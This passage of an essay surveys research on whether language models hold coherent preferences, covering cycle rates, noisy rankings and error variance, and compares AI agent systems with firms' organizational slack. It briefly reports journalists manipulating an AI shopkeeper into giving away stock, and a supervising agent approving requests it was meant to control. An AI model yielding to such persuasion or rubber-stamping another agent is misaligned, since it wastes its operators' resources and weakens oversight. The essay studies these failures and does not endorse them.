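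The shop improved because its sponsors replaced the model and changed its working conditions, not because the original shopkeeper learned from its losses. These changes happened together, so the results don't show how much each one helped. The improvement also had limits. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that its journalists had persuaded a version of the shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away its stock, and that the shopkeeper had lost hundreds of dollars.

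### How consistent language models' preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred. They then measured how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle.

A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1 percent for the largest models, which supports Omohundro and Yudkowsky's prediction.

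However, 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three. If only 1 percent of them formed cycles, that would still be about 207,000, and a dealer needs only one. The models also didn't always act on their preferences. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-ranked option a little over 60 percent of the time.

Newer studies that use similar questions mostly find that cycles are uncommon. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models on how far their choices between portfolios avoided cycles, where 1 means no cycles. The scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to some of the choices of each of seven recent models and used it to predict the rest, with an average accuracy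 of 94.4 percent. But the study's subtitle mentions a "utility-behavior gap", so a model that ranks outcomes consistently may not work harder for the ones it ranks higher.

The link with capability is less certain. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions. Some models strongly favored whichever option came first or second. Without them, the correlation was −0.60 on that set and −0.25 on another, where it was not statistically significant. The study keeps these models in its main results because a model is incoherent whatever the cause. But the cause matters to an agent trying to avoid losses, because it can correct for a bias toward the first option by asking itself the question in both orders.

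### A harder test

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a ranking to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each. If a model prefers a city making its river safe for boating over some other outcome, it should also prefer the city making the river safe for swimming over that outcome. If it doesn't, its preferences are circular, because it presumably prefers safe swimming to safe boating.

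They built 100 ladders of seven versions each and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. The table gives the share of comparisons that three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
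| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped models of every size, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge as models become more capable.

Their test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 5 percent chance of a reversal, a model would pass only

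0.95⁶ ≈ 73.5 percent

of the time, which is close to the best result. A pass rate of 58.6 percent corresponds to a reversal at about one step in twelve. Much of the gap between this study and the earlier ones therefore comes from counting a whole ladder as a failure when it contains a single mistake. Even so, one step in twelve is a lot of mistakes for questions in which one version is supposed to be better than the next.

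Models can also be inconsistent about what other people want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a person's description of her preferences and asked for numerical judgments, such as how much she would pay for a particular flight or apartment. No single set of values could reproduce the answers, and the inconsistencies were large. If a model buys flights based on such judgments, its mistakes harm the customer but have no effect on the model until she complains or stops using it.

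### One noisy ranking or several

A model that contradicts itself may have a single ranking and make random errors, or it may have several rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets two standards for a single ranking with random errors. Under the looser standard, a model fits a ranking if it chooses the higher-ranked moral principle at least half the time, while the stricter standard requires at least 90 percent. A model that chose the higher-ranked principle 60 percent of the time in every pair would meet only the looser standard.

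Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random errors alone could explain the contradictions. They asked seven downloadable models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. One OpenAI model preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

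Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking with random errors could not account for the patterns, even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. They propose that a model is a "parliament of thoughts", in which each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings. Suppose a model has three, and uses each a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
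- C, then A, then B

It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The same cycle appeared when the firm's sales, production and owners voted on three projects.

The rankings don't necessarily reflect values, however. Chawla and colleagues estimated that one model used nearly five rankings to compare the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. The model probably had patchy knowledge of the populations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, their method found essentially one ranking, so a parliament isn't a good description of every model. They also say only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and don't claim to have found these rankings inside the models.

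### Errors that follow no goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different kind of incoherence. They asked models the same question many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The term "error-incoherence" refers to variance divided by total error.

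This measure can rise even when a model becomes more reliable. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 40 | 10 |
| Variance | 60 | 30 |
| Total error | 100 | 40 |
| Error-incoherence | 60% | 75% |

The larger model has half the variance of the smaller one, but a higher share of its remaining error is random.

The study tested models such as Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which are now more than a year old, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to look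 like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This seems to conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning made models more consistent. But harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, which explains part of the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget for the same questions, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They also found more random errors when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same question, so difficulty can't fully explain the pattern.

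Random error also differs from cyclic preference. An agent that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gives the same answers every time, so its variance is zero, yet a dealer can exploit it. A model with high variance might have no stable preferences for a dealer to learn. It could still waste a lot of money, for example by ordering stock on Monday and canceling the order on Tuesday, and spare resources would cover that loss too.

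### What extra computation could do

A system with idle computers could search for its own inconsistencies. To check 500 outcomes it would have to compare each pair, which takes

500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750

comparisons. It could then look for cycles in the answers with ordinary arithmetic. For a million outcomes the number of comparisons is about 500 billion, and real situations don't come as a numbered list. A search of this kind would therefore work best for a narrow job, such as running a shop with a few hundred products.

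The system could also avoid the search by writing down a ranking and following it. Sorting 500 outcomes takes roughly 4,500 comparisons. The ranking would contain no cycles even if the system's answers did, because sorting skips most of the pairs. But it would depend partly on which pairs the system happened to compare.

Repeating a question and combining the answers reduces random error. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 attempts by o4-mini at the same science question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. In the invented example, averaging ten attempts would cut the larger model's variance from 30 to 3, and its error-incoherence from 75 to about 23 percent. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, since a system can't send a payment ten times and average the results. It could still average its plans before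 it acts.

Answering each question repeatedly doesn't remove a cycle that comes from several rankings, and it can make the cycle more frequent. If the model with three equally likely rankings answers each of the three questions once, its answers form a cycle a third of the time. If it answers each question nine times and goes with the majority, it chooses A over B about 86 percent of the time instead of 67, and the other two pairs change by the same amount. Its answers then form a cycle about 63 percent of the time. This calculated result suggests that extra computation could make such a system easier to exploit unless it also compares its answers with each other.

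More computation can also let a system function despite its inconsistencies. The system can keep a record of the options it has rejected, so that it never accepts anything worse than those. It can also run separate copies for separate jobs, each with its own consistent goal. A copy that recommends cheap hotels and one that recommends comfortable ones won't interfere with each other as long as they don't share a customer or a budget. The extra computing power keeps the two demands separate, as the paint factory's warehouse did.

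None of these studies varied how much money a model could afford to lose. Researchers could test whether slack preserves incoherence by giving identical AI shopkeepers different budgets, letting them adjust their own instructions, and recording whether the poorer ones stopped contradicting themselves sooner.

### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

Cyert and March's firm needs slack partly because its members can leave, which the parts of an AI system usually can't do. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, observes that AI agents don't defend their status or form informal coalitions, and that people can copy, reset and redeploy them with few social consequences. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, similarly contrast firms, where contracts help determine incentives,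 with systems of AI agents, where incentives come from a reward function that somebody specifies.

Many AI systems divide work among agents with different roles. A programming system may have one agent that plans, one that writes code and one that reviews it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agents have different functions but no objectives of their own, because they exist only to serve the system's goal. If so, it seems that none of them needs a payment to stay. The minimum payments in Cyert and March's definition of slack would then be zero, and all the system's resources would count as slack, which would make the definition useless for comparing systems.

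Slack can still act as a buffer in a system of several AI agents. Suppose the planning agent is told to finish by noon and the reviewing agent is told to reject any code without tests. With enough computing power to write the tests before noon, the system can follow both instructions. Otherwise, its designer can change one of the instructions, whereas a firm can't rewrite its finance director's goals.

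Human sales and finance directors have their own reasons to disagree, but adding a second AI agent doesn't necessarily add a second point of view. Liu warns that agents can repeat one another's errors and create artificial consensus. The shopkeeper and its manager in Project Vend were both Claude models, which may be why the manager approved so many of the requests it was supposed to control.

The comparison works better when agents represent different people. Suppose two departments each have an agent that books time on the same computers. If each needs 60 hours, the agents conflict when only 100 are available but not when 130 are. These agents have claims because the departments behind them can complain or take their business elsewhere. When users compete for scarce things such as appointment slots, the bargain is among people, and the agents only carry it out. Lee and colleagues suggest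 that agents for well-resourced users might monopolize such things, and that the platform could respond by limiting how many each agent takes.

The company that develops an AI model is also a coalition, with customers, investors, employees and regulators to satisfy. It might promise its safety staff a model that refuses risky requests and its sales staff a model that rarely refuses anything. If the company trains the model on both promises, the model could inherit the unresolved conflict. Chawla and colleagues suggest something similar, tracing a model's several rankings partly to the many people who rate its answers during training and may apply different values. More computing power won't help when the two promises require different answers to the same request.
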